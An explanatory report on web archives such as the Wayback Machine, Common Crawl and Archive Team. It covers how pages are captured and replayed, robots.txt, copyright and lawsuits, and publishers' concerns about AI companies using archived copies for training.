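# Web archives and AI: the Internet Archive, Archive Team and the lawful reuse of archived copies

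## How websites are copied, and which rules apply

A web archive is a collection of dated copies of web pages, kept so that people can consult them later. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library in the United States that has been copying web pages since 1996. Archive Team, a loose group of volunteers, copies websites that are about to close. Common Crawl, a nonprofit foundation, periodically copies a wide sample of the web and publishes the files for anyone to download. Many national libraries collect their own country's websites. Archives do most of this copying without asking each site's owner.

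Archives exist because web pages disappear. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, sampled just under a million pages that Common Crawl had saved between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of them no longer existed, and the share was 38% for pages from 2013. The count was cautious, because Pew treated a page as gone only if its address returned one of nine error codes. A page that still loaded but had entirely different text counted as still existing.

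AI companies have given these collections a second use as training data, the text and other material from which a language model learns, because archives hold a great deal of text. Some news publishers now block archives because an AI company could take their articles from an archive's copy instead of the publisher's own site. This report calls that route indirect access. Whether it is allowed depends on who may copy a page and on what legal basis, who may read the copy, and who may process copies in bulk, all of which vary by archive and country.

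### One article, from the newspaper to the archive's reader

Boston College Law Library's *Using Archived Web Content in Your Research* explains that when a browser opens a web page, it first retrieves one file, which contains instructions to retrieve others, possibly from different servers. The browser then assembles the page from all of them. An archive that wants to copy a newspaper article therefore has to collect the photographs, style sheets and scripts as well as the words. It uses a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically by following links or a list of addresses. The crawler requests each file from the server that holds it, much as a browser would.

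The crawler then writes what it received into a WARC (Web ARChive) file. *The stack* (2021), by Karl-Rainer Blumenthal, a web archivist at the Internet Archive's Archive-It service, compares the format to a ZIP file, a single container with many files inside. Each entry is called a "record". One record near the top lists who made the file, when, and with which software. Separate records hold the crawler's request and the server's response, including the original HTML or image. If the crawler returns later and finds a photograph unchanged, it can save space by writing a short "revisit" record that points to the earlier copy.

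Every record in a WARC file must carry a date, according to the Library of Congress' *WARC, Web ARChive file format*, and the date makes the copy useful as evidence. A capture is one copy of a page made at one moment, and an archive may hold hundreds of captures of the same address. The Internet Archive began with a simpler format called ARC. The International Organization for Standardization approved WARC in 2009, and enough archives now use it that software written for one collection can generally read another.

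Reading through all the records in order to find one article would be impractical, so software copies the record headers into a separate index that it can search by address and date. Archives that serve individual pages usually compress each record separately, so the software can go directly to one record and decompress only that one. When a reader types the article's address into the Wayback Machine and picks 3 March 2019, the software searches the index, finds the response record and sends its contents to the reader's browser. The browser then requests the page's photographs and style sheets. If the crawler missed one of these files, the page loads without it.

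### Four acts

The archive has now copied the article, stored it and shown it to a reader. It could also give bulk access, which means supplying thousands or millions of archived pages, as files or through an automated interface, for others to process by computer.

An archive can stop after any of these acts. A library may copy and keep a website without showing it to anyone. Common Crawl mainly supplies bulk files, while the Wayback Machine mainly shows pages to people. Its director, Mark Graham, describes it as "built for human readers". In its guidance on publishers that block it, the Internet Archive lists rate limits, filtering and monitoring as its defences against abusive access. These measures limit speed and volume, and a program that requests pages slowly enough looks much like a human reader, so the difference between showing pages and supplying them in bulk is partly a matter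 of degree.

Publishers object to some of the four more than others. A newspaper that has corrected or withdrawn an article may not want archives to display the old version, while one that sells licences to AI companies has most to lose from bulk access.

### Copyright and its exceptions

Copyright protects the newspaper's article automatically. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, protection starts when an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as by writing it down. The owner need not register the work, although owners of US works must register (or be refused registration) before they can sue. Copyright covers the article's wording, but anyone may use the facts it reports. For work written by employees, copyright generally lasts 95 years from publication, so practically everything newspaper staff have written for the web is still protected.

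US law gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies to the public and display it publicly, among other things. Anyone else needs permission or an exception. The four acts do not all involve the same rights, so a legal basis for one does not necessarily cover another. The crawler makes a reproduction, and replaying the page to readers is a public display. Handing WARC files to a company looks like distribution, and the company will then make its own reproductions. The owner has no exclusive right over mere possession of a copy, but an archive that duplicates its files to guard against loss, as Archive-It does, is reproducing them again.

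Several exceptions matter for archives:

- **Fair use** is the rule in United States law that allows some copying without permission after weighing four factors. Courts apply it case by case, so an archive that relies on it seldom knows in advance that it is safe. US law also has a narrower exception for some copying by libraries and archives.
- **Text and data mining**, or TDM, is automated analysis of large amounts of text or data to find patterns. European Union law has copyright exceptions for it, and the broadest of them gives way if the owner has made a rights reservation, a statement that its works may not be mined.
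- **Legal deposit** is a duty or power under which designated libraries receive or collect a country's publications. In many countries it now includes websites.

None of these makes an open web page free to copy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of AI training, states in a footnote that "publicly available" is "not synonymous with 'authorized'", as quoted in a law-firm note on Mondaq. The footnote does not settle whether copying such pages can be fair use.

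An owner does not give permission to copy by failing to block a crawler. Meltwater, a company that sold news excerpts to subscribers, argued in a US court that the Associated Press had licensed Meltwater's copying by not using robots.txt to keep it out. The court rejected the argument, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) reported. The U.S. Copyright Office has since taken a similar position on AI, saying that requiring copyright owners to opt out is inconsistent with the basic principle of consent. The Office advises Congress and does not bind the courts, but here it is restating how copyright ordinarily works.

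### robots.txt

By contrast, the web's own convention lets a crawler visit a site unless the owner has asked it not to in a text file called robots.txt. The convention was a response to problems that crawlers caused in 1993 and 1994. According to The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), some swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly, while others followed endless trees of generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as voting. The document's account of these problems does not mention copyright. Martijn Koster had proposed a remedy in 1993, and a mailing list of robot authors reached a consensus on 30 June 1994. When Koster (1994) announced the result three days later in *ANNOUNCE*, most crawlers then in operation either already used the standard or had promised to.

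It stayed an informal agreement for 28 years. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as RFC 9309, written by Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*. The file sits at the top level of a site and consists of groups. Each group names one or more crawlers and then gives the paths they may or may not fetch. A news site that welcomes an archive but refuses AI companies might publish this:

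```
User-agent: archive.org_bot
Disallow:

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search
```

The first crawler named is Archive-It's. An empty Disallow line forbids nothing, so that crawler may fetch the whole site. GPTBot, which collects pages for OpenAI, and CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, may fetch nothing. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file does not name, and these may fetch anything except the search pages. A named crawler follows only its own group, so Archive-It's crawler may fetch the search pages too, which the site owner may not have intended.

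The standard also lets a crawler fetch anything from a site that has no robots.txt. If the server fails when the crawler requests the file, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. The 1994 document stated that nobody enforced it, and the RFC says that crawlers "are requested to honor" its rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A site owner who wants to keep a crawler out needs a password, a paywall or a block on the server.

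The number of crawlers that comply is less certain. The best evidence comes from *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 40 days of logs from 36 Duke University websites and identified 130 crawlers that declared who they were. On one busy site, the researchers published three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules got stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely fetched the file at all. Some of the apparent disobedience came from other crawlers using the name of one that complies, and one university's sites may not attract the same visitors as a newspaper. The paper also cites a much smaller study in which seven AI crawlers visited a site. The six whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt did so. ByteDance had made no such promise, and its crawler did not obey. Both results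 make sense if operators that promise to obey are more likely to do so, and many operators never promise.

Archives also sometimes ignore robots.txt. Archive-It's standard crawler follows the file by default, but institutions using the service can set it to ignore the file for a given site. The Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would stop relying on robots.txt, and Archive Team ignores it on principle.

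The other limit is that the syntax lets a rule name a crawler but not a purpose. The news site above cannot write a rule that lets archive.org_bot copy an article for human readers but forbids everyone to train a model on the copy. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarizes a September 2024 meeting where engineers, publishers and AI companies discussed this problem. One crawl often has several uses, because search engine operators also train AI models and many AI developers rely on pages that a third party collected. Robots.txt is also a separate file that doesn't move with the content, so a crawler that fetches the article from the Internet Archive finds the Internet Archive's robots.txt, not the newspaper's.

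A publisher that objects to AI training on archived copies can use robots.txt only to block the archive entirely, which means giving up preservation to avoid the risk. Participants at the meeting expected this kind of "collateral damage". Search Engine Land reports that an IETF working group has drafted an extra line for robots.txt that would state permitted uses.

Website owners have used robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers even though it is a crude tool. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, reports that between April 2023 and April 2024 these restrictions grew from almost none to cover more than 5% of the text in large web datasets, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

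### Why AI companies want archived text

The most obvious reason is quantity, since large models need terabytes of training data and an archive has already collected the pages. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* also describes archived news as structured, dated and attributed writing that has built up over decades. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* quotes Robert Hahn, who heads licensing at *The Guardian*, as saying that AI businesses look for "readily available, structured databases of content". The date matters because a live page may have changed several times since it was first posted, while a capture preserves the wording as it was on a known day.

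Some archived text no longer exists anywhere else. For the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam checked the 5.4 million addresses in Pew's full dataset against the Wayback Machine. About 26% of all the addresses were dead. The Wayback Machine held copies for 16% of the total, leaving about 10% dead with no copy there. The 16% figure somewhat overstates the archive's coverage, because Pew drew many of its addresses from Common Crawl, whose recent files the Wayback Machine has absorbed. Among dead general web pages from 2013, the Wayback Machine held copies of about four in ten.

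Old captures are also attractive because a new robots.txt rule does not change copies that already exist. A newspaper that began refusing GPTBot in 2023 did not affect the copy that an archive made on 3 March 2019. The Next Web cites a 2023 *Washington Post* analysis that found data from the Internet Archive in major training datasets. However, the Internet Archive also holds books, recordings and software, so the finding does not establish that the datasets included captures of news articles.

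## The Internet Archive and its Wayback Machine

Brewster Kahle, a computer engineer and entrepreneur, founded the Internet Archive in San Francisco in 1996. One of its first web collections, gathered with the Smithsonian Institution, covered that year's US presidential election. The Smithsonian's National Museum of American History displayed the candidates' websites on a computer next to campaign buttons from the 1800s. The Wayback Machine opened to the public in October 2001, according to Wikipedia's article *Wayback Machine*.

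The Wayback Machine held more than 866 billion web pages in May 2024 (Internet Archive, 2024) and passed one trillion in October 2025 (Internet Archive, *One Trillion Web Pages Archived*, 2025). Each capture is counted separately, so a home page saved a thousand times adds a thousand to the total. The total grew by roughly 260 million a day between those dates. Columbia Journalism Review put the daily intake in autumn 2024 much higher, at about a billion addresses, but that figure probably includes the images, scripts and style sheets that a crawler fetches along with each page.

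The Archive is a tax-exempt charity with a staff in the low hundreds. Its budget is tens of millions of dollars a year and comes from donations, grants and fees for services such as scanning books. Its director of philanthropy counted 200,000 donors in 2025. It has 800,000 daily users, according to an Ars Technica article reposted on safest.space.

In 2025 Senator Alex Padilla of California designated the Internet Archive a federal depository library, one of more than 1,000 that make US government publications available to the public. Padilla told the Senate that the Supreme Court and every federal circuit court had cited information from its archives (Congressional Record, 2025). The designation adds to the Archive's standing and may help with fundraising. It gives the Archive no rights over newspaper articles, and works written by the US government already have no US copyright.

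### Where the captures come from

Much of the collection comes from the Archive's own crawlers, which tend to find sites that many others link to and miss pages that nothing links to. For many years the Archive also received crawls from Alexa Internet, a web-traffic company that Kahle co-founded and Amazon later bought and closed. It takes in other groups' collections too, including Archive Team's copies of closing websites.

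Anyone can add a page with Save Page Now, which captures the page once and does not add its address to the list for later crawls, according to the Internet Archive's help page *Using the Wayback Machine*. Archiveteam's wiki page *Internet Archive* gives a limit of 150 captures a day for someone without an account. Software now makes many of these requests. A plugin that the Internet Archive built with Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, scans a WordPress site for links, requests captures of linked pages that have no copy, and redirects readers to the archived copy when a link breaks.

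With Archive-It, the Internet Archive's subscription service, a library or university chooses the sites and the Archive crawls and stores them. Under the University of California, San Francisco Library's *Web Archives Collecting Policy*, for example, archivists select the websites, Archive-It runs the crawler and keeps the files, and site owners who want to take part can allow the crawler by name in robots.txt. In *1 Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025), the University of Alberta Library put its contribution at more than 817 million documents, or 42.1 terabytes.

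A new capture appears in the Wayback Machine only after the software indexes it. The help page gives a normal delay of three to ten hours. In an exchange published in beSpacific's *Way Back Machine and delayed indexing of pages*, Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told a government documents librarian that indexing had not been keeping up with archiving. Captures of news sites fell by 87% during 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Wayback Machine*. Some news pages are missing because publishers blocked the Archive and others because of the Archive's own technical trouble, but an empty calendar does not show the reason.

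### How the Archive has treated robots.txt

For about its first two decades, the Archive checked robots.txt at two points. The crawler read the file before copying a site, and the Wayback Machine read it again before showing anyone the copies, as a 2017 post on the archivists' blog inkdroid describes. The second check relied on the site's current file, so a rule that a newspaper added in 2013 would also hide pages the Archive had captured in 1999.

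In 2013 the Internet Archive told site owners that they could remove their documents from the Wayback Machine and stop future crawls by adding a robots.txt rule for a crawler called ia_archiver. Graham later pointed out that the name belonged to Alexa Internet's crawler, not the Archive's.

The arrangement arose partly from a dispute in 2002, when the Archive excluded a site critical of the Church of Scientology after the church's lawyers complained. On the Archive's forum, Licquia (2002) wrote in *exclusions from the Wayback Machine* of being "absolutely outraged" and accused the Archive of censorship. That December, archivists and librarians, with the Internet Archive taking part, drew up recommendations known as the Oakland Archive Policy.

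The policy sorted removal requests by who made them and why. A site's owner could have it removed from the archive by editing robots.txt, which also served as proof that they controlled the site. If someone else complained of copyright infringement, the archive was to check the claim before acting, and if they only objected to a site's political or religious content, it was generally to do nothing. The IT Law Wiki describes the policy as the protocol the Archive relied on to collect and show pages.

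Robots.txt was a flawed proof of control because whoever buys an expired domain name can publish a robots.txt file there. Companies that buy up such names often publish one that blocks all crawlers, and each time this happened, the previous owner's site disappeared from the Wayback Machine. In *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (April 2017), the Internet Archive reported that it received complaints about these disappearances almost daily. It also gave a second reason for change, which was that site owners write robots.txt mostly to keep duplicate pages and large files out of search results, while an archive wants a complete copy that includes them.

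A few months before its 2017 post, the Archive stopped consulting robots.txt for US government and military sites, both for crawling and for display, and ran into no problems. In the post, it said it was "looking to do this more broadly" but gave no date. People often misread this as an announcement that the Archive would ignore robots.txt everywhere.

The comments under the post show that site owners used the file for more than search rankings. A volunteer who ran a technical site on donated hardware used it to steer crawlers away from pages that took a lot of computing power to generate. Someone else did not want the Archive to keep a résumé that included a phone number. Graham answered most objections by saying that owners could email the Archive.

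The inkdroid post made the better case against the change. A robots.txt file is public, so anyone can see what an owner has asked of an archive. If the archive ignores the request, the owner can still block the crawler at the server, where nobody else can see the decision, and the two sides end up in an arms race. Many small publishers also lack the power of a government department, so a rule that suits government sites may not suit them.

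The Archive's current treatment of robots.txt is unclear. Its help page still lists the file among the reasons why a site may be missing and advises owners who want to be included to check it. The same page recommends installing the toolbar of Alexa Internet, a company that no longer exists, so parts of the page are years out of date. But more than 340 local newspapers now use robots.txt to keep the Archive out, and the Archive complains that such blocks leave holes in the record. That complaint would make little sense if its crawlers ignored the rules, so they probably obey rules addressed to them at least some of the time. It is harder to tell whether a new rule still hides old captures, although the current instructions for removing a site no longer mention the file.

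Archive-It does document how its crawlers treat robots.txt. Its standard crawler obeys the file by default. A second crawler, Brozzler, obeys most exclusions but by default ignores those on images and style sheets, as well as any requested delay between visits. A library that does not want to override the file altogether can let the crawl obey it and then add the few blocked files it needs.

### Getting a site removed

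A site owner who wants captures removed has to write to the Archive. Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* tells owners to include the web addresses, the period to exclude, the period when they controlled the site, and anything else that would help staff understand the request. Staff then review the request, but the Archive does not guarantee an outcome. Copyright claims and requests about intimate images published without consent go through separate procedures.

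The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* form defines control as having held, during the period in question, the domain name, hosting account or social media account that posted the material. Someone who bought an expired domain in 2020 therefore has no claim over captures from 2005. Each request may cover only one domain or account, and being named on a page is typically not enough to qualify.

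If the Archive agrees, a reader who enters the address sees the message "This URL has been excluded from the Wayback Machine," with no reason or date. A Gizmodo reporter saw this message while looking for an old post on a company's blogs. According to Gizmodo's *When the Internet Archive Forgets*, a spokesman said the Archive had acted on a copyright takedown request that the company's business manager sent two days after Vice published an article. That timing illustrates a weakness of removal on request, because people most want a page gone when someone has started to look at it. Archive Team's volunteers keep their own public record, *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which contributors revised more than 130 times between December 2025 and August 2026.

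When the Archive excludes captures from the Wayback Machine, it does not necessarily delete them. In its instructions, it offers only to exclude captures and does not promise to erase the underlying WARC files. In 2003 a fault made supposedly hidden captures visible again, which shows that the files stayed on the Archive's servers, at least in the past. The fault led to a lawsuit, described below.

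### Limits on bulk access, and what researchers can get

The Wayback Machine shows visitors any capture that the Archive has not excluded, but they generally need to know the page's address. They can search for the home pages of more than 350 million sites, but they cannot search the full text of archived pages. The Archive's terms of use grant access for scholarship and research only, and the public cannot download most of the WARC files from its large crawls. The Archive used to package lost websites for people who wanted their own site back, but it no longer does.

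A programmer can work around the lack of search by querying the index, which lists every capture of an address or a whole domain. The Archive limits these queries to 60 requests a minute, according to *Web Archive in 2026* by Archivarix, a company that sells the restoration of old websites. Above that limit the server returns an error, and if the program keeps sending requests, the Archive blocks its network address for a period that doubles with each offence.

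Limits like this slow down one machine. If the same ceiling applied to the pages themselves, downloading a million articles from a single address would take about twelve days, but a hundred addresses in parallel could do it in under three hours. Commercial scraping services rent out far more addresses than that. This is presumably why the Archive also uses filtering and monitoring to detect patterns in the requests. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (February 2026), Graham acknowledged that the Archive's systems could improve and wrote that it was working with publishers on technical solutions.

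Researchers can run supervised analyses of Archive-It collections through the Archives Research Compute Hub (ARCH), which the Archive opened in 2023. A user picks a collection and a type of output, such as a list of the domains in it, a graph of which sites link to which, the extracted text of the pages, or the names of people and places that appear in them. The Archive's computers process the WARC files and the user downloads the result. The output can include the full text of the pages, so this is a form of bulk access. Users need permission from the library that built the collection and from the Archive, but not from the owners of the websites.

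The Archive itself also processes captures in bulk and publishes an interface for browsing the result. When the online magazine Salon announced in 2026 that it was closing after 31 years, the Archive built an experimental tool for browsing more than 250,000 of Salon's articles by more than 20,000 writers (Internet Archive, *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism*, 2026). To build it, the Archive had to run software over the whole collection, much as a data-mining company would, though for a very different purpose.

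### The restrictions of September 2026

The Archive had trouble with floods of traffic well before 2026. In May 2024 attackers sent it tens of thousands of fake requests a second, and that October it suffered another such attack while hackers stole the details of 31 million user accounts. Those attackers wanted to do damage. A scraper wants the pages, but the load on the servers can look much the same. In 2025 Archive-It's status page was already reporting disruptions caused by bots, according to a subscriber in the support-forum thread *Impact of bots on Wayback?*

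By September 2026 many people who followed a link to the Wayback Machine were getting error 429, "Too Many Requests", sometimes after a single click. On 15 September Graham explained in a post on the Archive's blog, *An Update on Wayback Machine Access*, that waves of automated requests had been hitting the service and that the defences the Archive had put up to keep it running sometimes blocked real people. He apologised and promised that the Archive would get better at telling abusive bots from readers. The Archive had rewritten the error page, and anyone blocked by mistake could write in with their operating system, browser and network address. Sakis (2026), a German-language technology blogger, summarised the post the next day in *Wayback Machine 429*.

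The post drew about 330 comments on the forum Hacker News within a day. One commenter could not get through at all with a VPN, a service that sends many customers' traffic through shared addresses. Another had no trouble at home but usually failed from company networks and airport wifi. A third traced the problem to the Wayback Machine's own calendar, where moving the mouse over a date requests that day's captures, so sweeping across a month sends dozens of requests.

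These are individual reports that nobody has checked systematically, but they fit the way rate limits work. The server counts requests by network address, so an office of five hundred people who share one address may look like a single very busy machine, while a scraper with thousands of addresses looks like thousands of readers making few requests each. Rate limits therefore tend to restrict the people they are meant to protect.

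Graham did not identify the source of the traffic. Some commenters suspected paid scraping services that fetch the Wayback Machine's copy when the original site refuses their bots. That would be the kind of indirect access publishers fear, but Sakis notes that there is no proof.

### Two lawsuits over web captures

Healthcare Advocates, a Philadelphia company that helps patients deal with insurers, sued a competitor in 2003. The competitor's law firm, Harding Earley, used the Wayback Machine to view old versions of the company's website. Healthcare Advocates had just added a robots.txt file to hide them, but the Wayback Machine's check malfunctioned on the days the firm looked, and it showed some of them. Healthcare Advocates then sued the firm for copyright infringement and for circumventing an access control. It also sued the Internet Archive, which settled.

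In 2007 a federal court in Pennsylvania ruled for the law firm, holding that viewing and printing the pages to defend a client was fair use. The court also accepted that robots.txt, ordinarily only a request, could count as an access control in this setting because the Archive had built its display software to enforce it. But that control was not working when the firm viewed the pages, so the firm had not circumvented it. The ruling covers a reader's use of archived pages. Because of the settlement, the court never had to decide whether the Archive could make and show the copies.

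Suzanne Shell ran a website for parents in dispute with child-protection agencies, with a notice that anyone who copied it agreed to pay $5,000 a page. The Archive removed its copies of the site at Shell's request, but she then demanded $100,000. In 2006 the Archive asked a federal court to declare that it had not infringed her copyright, and Shell counterclaimed for infringement, breach of contract, theft and racketeering.

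In February 2007 the court, in Colorado, dismissed the theft and racketeering claims. It let the contract claim proceed because it could not decide from the written pleadings alone whether the Archive had agreed to the notice. The copyright claim also remained, since the Archive had not asked the court to dismiss it. Two months later the parties settled, and the Archive publicly acknowledged Shell's copyright and said it had no wish to keep the pages of people who did not want them archived. The Archive had started the case to establish that its copying was lawful, but the settlement left that question undecided. The contract question also matters, since many news sites now have terms that forbid automated copying.

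### Books and records

The Archive's much larger lawsuits concerned other collections. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, four publishers sued over a programme that scanned printed books and lent out the scans. The Archive's policy was to lend no more copies at once than it or its partner libraries held on paper, but it dropped that limit for some weeks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A federal court ruled for the publishers in 2023, and an appeals court upheld the decision in September 2024. O'Toole (2025) noted in *Internet Archive milestone* that more than 500,000 books could no longer be borrowed afterwards. In the other case, record companies sued over the Great 78 Project, which digitised and streamed old 78 rpm records. They had claimed hundreds of millions of dollars in damages by the time the parties settled in September 2025 on undisclosed terms.

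Web archiving differs from both in ways that help the Archive. The publishers were already selling libraries licences to lend e-books, so the Archive's free scans competed directly with those licences. Until recently nobody sold a newspaper's web page as it had looked on 3 March 2019. The newspaper had also put the page on the open web itself, whereas the Archive had to scan printed books to make digital copies. And few website owners have the means or the motive to sue that large publishers and record companies do.

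The appeals court rejected an argument that the Archive might want to use for web pages. It held that lending a scan was not "transformative", meaning that the scan served the same purpose as the original book and added nothing new. A capture of a news article also serves the original's purpose, which is to let people read the article. The Archive would answer that a dated copy has a separate purpose, as evidence of what was published and when. That argument is stronger for a page that has since changed or vanished than for one still online. The court also found that the lending was not commercial, which would help the Archive in a case about the web.

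### Whether the practice is lawful or only unchallenged

No US court appears to have ruled on whether the Wayback Machine may copy and display web pages without permission. Its thirty years of operation and the many court decisions that cite its captures are evidence that owners tolerate it. The Archive also supplies certified records for use in legal proceedings. But a judge who accepts a capture as proof of what a page contained has not decided whether the Archive was allowed to make it.

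In Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, compares a publisher that blocks the Archive to a newspaper that forbids libraries to keep copies of its paper. The comparison is persuasive as a point about history but weak as a legal argument. A library that buys a newspaper owns that copy, and can keep and lend it without making another. The Archive has to make a copy to have anything to keep, and another each time it shows the page. Rulings that let Google copy books to make them searchable give the Archive's defenders stronger support, although Google showed its users short extracts and the Wayback Machine shows the whole page.

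Removal on request is probably the main reason for the lack of lawsuits. An owner who objects can have a page removed by sending an email, which is quicker and cheaper than hiring a lawyer. The registration requirement also discourages suits. To claim statutory damages, an owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began, and most people who run websites have never registered anything. But removal is not a defence if the original copying was unlawful.

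An owner who had registered in time could claim statutory damages of between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For a newspaper with thousands of registered articles, the total could exceed what the Archive could pay. A court must waive statutory damages for nonprofit libraries and archives that had reasonable grounds to believe their use was fair. But the waiver applies to infringement by reproducing a work, so it would clearly cover making the capture but might not cover displaying it to the public.

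AI has also changed what a newspaper could gain by suing. One of the four fair use factors is the effect on the market for the work. When old web pages had almost no market, the Archive could argue that it cost publishers nothing, but several publishers now sell their back catalogues to AI companies. If a publisher could show that the Wayback Machine was supplying the same articles for free, it could point to a loss, and an email asking for removal would no longer be an adequate remedy.

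## Archive Team's emergency copies of closing websites

Many of the Wayback Machine's copies of vanished websites come from Archive Team. Jason Scott founded the group in 2009, the year Yahoo closed GeoCities, a free service on which people had been building home pages since the 1990s. Archive Team is not a formal organisation and has no official spokesperson. Its members meet on IRC, an old text-chat system, and rent servers with money from their regular jobs. In 2023 the German news site netzpolitik.org interviewed three of them under pseudonyms for *Shutdowns don’t stop during the weekends*, and one called the work "an expensive hobby".

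Archive Team is not part of the Internet Archive, though people often think it is. Its volunteers write on one of their wiki pages, "We're not Internet Archive. (We do what we want.)" According to Archive Team's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a few members have ties to the Internet Archive, but most are unconnected volunteers. The group chooses what to copy and how, and the Internet Archive stores the copies.

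Archive Team's members find sites to copy through *Deathwatch*, a wiki page that lists announced closures by date. Entries for late 2026 include the Russian investigative newspaper Novaya Gazeta, which was to switch off its servers on 9 November, and Pillowfort, a blogging site for fans, which was to close on 4 December. The group also copies sites that are in no immediate danger. By 2023 it had saved more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) from the web version of Telegram, a messaging service. It saves pages linked on Reddit too, reasoning that a link posted by a person suggests someone valued the page.

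### ArchiveBot and the Warrior

For smaller sites, the volunteers use a program described in Archive Team's *ArchiveBot*. Someone with permission from the operators of a chat channel types a command and a start address into the channel. Anyone else has to ask them. The bot fetches the first page, follows its links to other pages on the site, and continues until it finds nothing new. By default it also saves the outside pages that the site links to, but it doesn't follow the links on those pages. While a job runs, volunteers can slow it down or tell it to skip certain addresses, and anyone can watch its progress on a public web page.

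Volunteers around the world run the crawling machines, each of which usually handles two or three sites. Each machine writes WARC files and uploads them to a staging server. Once someone approves the batch, the files go to the Internet Archive. The bot can usually handle a site of up to a few million addresses. It cannot run JavaScript, so it misses text that loads only after a page opens in a browser. In the winter of 2018–19, a faulty script overwrote six weeks of one machine's work, about 6.8 tebibytes, and any affected site that had closed in the meantime could not be copied again.

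One machine cannot copy a very large site before a deadline, and the site's server would probably block a single address that requested so many pages. Archive Team therefore uses *ArchiveTeam Warrior*, software that volunteers install on their own computers. A central server called the tracker holds a list of everything to copy, divided into items such as one post, one forum thread or a batch of user profiles. Each Warrior requests an item from the tracker, downloads the pages into a small WARC file, and may report further items it finds in them. It then uploads the file to another server, which merges many small files into one of several gigabytes and sends that to the Internet Archive. If a volunteer switches off the computer halfway through, the tracker eventually gives the item to someone else.

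Archive Team does not want Warriors running through a VPN, on café wifi or in a heavily censored country, because the server or network might return an error page or an altered one, which would enter the archive as if it were the original. For similar reasons, the Internet Archive accepts WARC files into the Wayback Machine only from people it has approved.

Archive Team prefers many separate home connections because if a site bans one address, the project loses only one volunteer. Commercial scrapers use home addresses for the same reason, and a website's server would have trouble telling them from the volunteers. Unlike those scrapers, the Warrior has a tracker administrator who limits how fast items go out, to avoid overloading the site, but the site's owner has no say in the limit. Members call this method "distributed preservation of service", a joke about the distributed denial-of-service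 attacks that knock websites offline.

### Google+, Yahoo Groups and goo.gl

GeoCities was small by later standards. In a blog post, the Internet Archive estimated that it may never have held more than 10 or 15 terabytes at once, while Google+, Google's social network, probably held petabytes. Google announced in October 2018 that it would close the consumer version by August 2019, then moved the date up to April after a second data breach. WS-DL, a university research group that studies web archives, found in February 2019 that archives held less than 1% of Google+ pages (*Google+ Is Being Shuttered, Have We Preserved Enough of It?*).

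Archive Team started copying in March and was still calling for volunteers on the 28th, five days before Google+ closed. The volunteers' machines worked in batches of 100 profiles and processed 111 million profiles in one hour near the end. According to Archive Team's *Google+*, the team saved 98.6% of profiles but only part of the communities (discussion groups).

The 98.6% figure counts profiles, and it probably overstates how much of the content survived. TechSpot's *Google+ legacy to carry on postmortem thanks to the Internet Archive* (2019) warned that images might not be saved at full size and that discussions with more than 500 comments might lose some of them. The project left out private posts. NDTV (2019) reported that users who did not want their public posts archived had to delete the posts or their accounts. They had a few weeks to do this, if they had heard about the project.

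The effort to save Yahoo Groups went worse. In mid-October 2019 Yahoo, then owned by the telecoms company Verizon, announced that on 14 December it would delete everything users had posted there over 18 years. Rhizome (2019), a digital art organisation with its own web-archiving tools, called this "unfortunately typical" of such emergencies, with short notice, users spread over many small communities, and much of the valuable material behind a login. Archivists had already saved 1.8 billion messages by October 2018, which they estimated was 86% of the total, according to *Verizon kills email accounts of archivists trying to save Yahoo Groups history*.

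To reach the photos and files inside a group, however, a volunteer had to join it with a Yahoo account. Volunteers wrote scripts to automate part of the joining, but days before the deadline Yahoo banned the accounts they were using. In a blog post that Vice quoted, they called rejoining the groups one by one "an impossible task". *Verizon reportedly blocks archivists from Yahoo Groups days before deletion* reported their estimate that they had lost access to 80% of the material they were trying to save. They still had what they had already downloaded, according to a commenter under Techdirt's *Verizon Is Undermining Efforts To Archive Yahoo Groups…For No Coherent Reason*, who was correcting readers who thought those copies had disappeared.

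Verizon replied that the 128 people involved had broken its terms of service and could not have their accounts back. It added that keeping the old content was too expensive because hardly anyone used it. That explains why Verizon wanted to stop hosting the groups, but not why it stopped others from copying them. Privacy would have been a better reason, because members of a closed group wrote for each other, not for a stranger who joined to copy everything. Rhizome suggested saving representative samples instead, which would mean copying far less of this material, though someone would have to choose the samples.

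The 2025 rescue was different because it had to save a set of redirections. Google's goo.gl service turned long web addresses into short ones. Google stopped creating new short links in 2019, and Google (2024) announced on its developers' blog that the existing ones would stop working on 25 August 2025. It later decided to keep links that people had used in late 2024. Links that nobody had clicked recently were still due to stop working, and some of those are in print. WS-DL's *Who Cares About All Those Old goo.gl Links Anyway?* (2025) examined one technical paper from 2017 that gave goo.gl links for 26 data sets, and found that one of those links was due to stop working.

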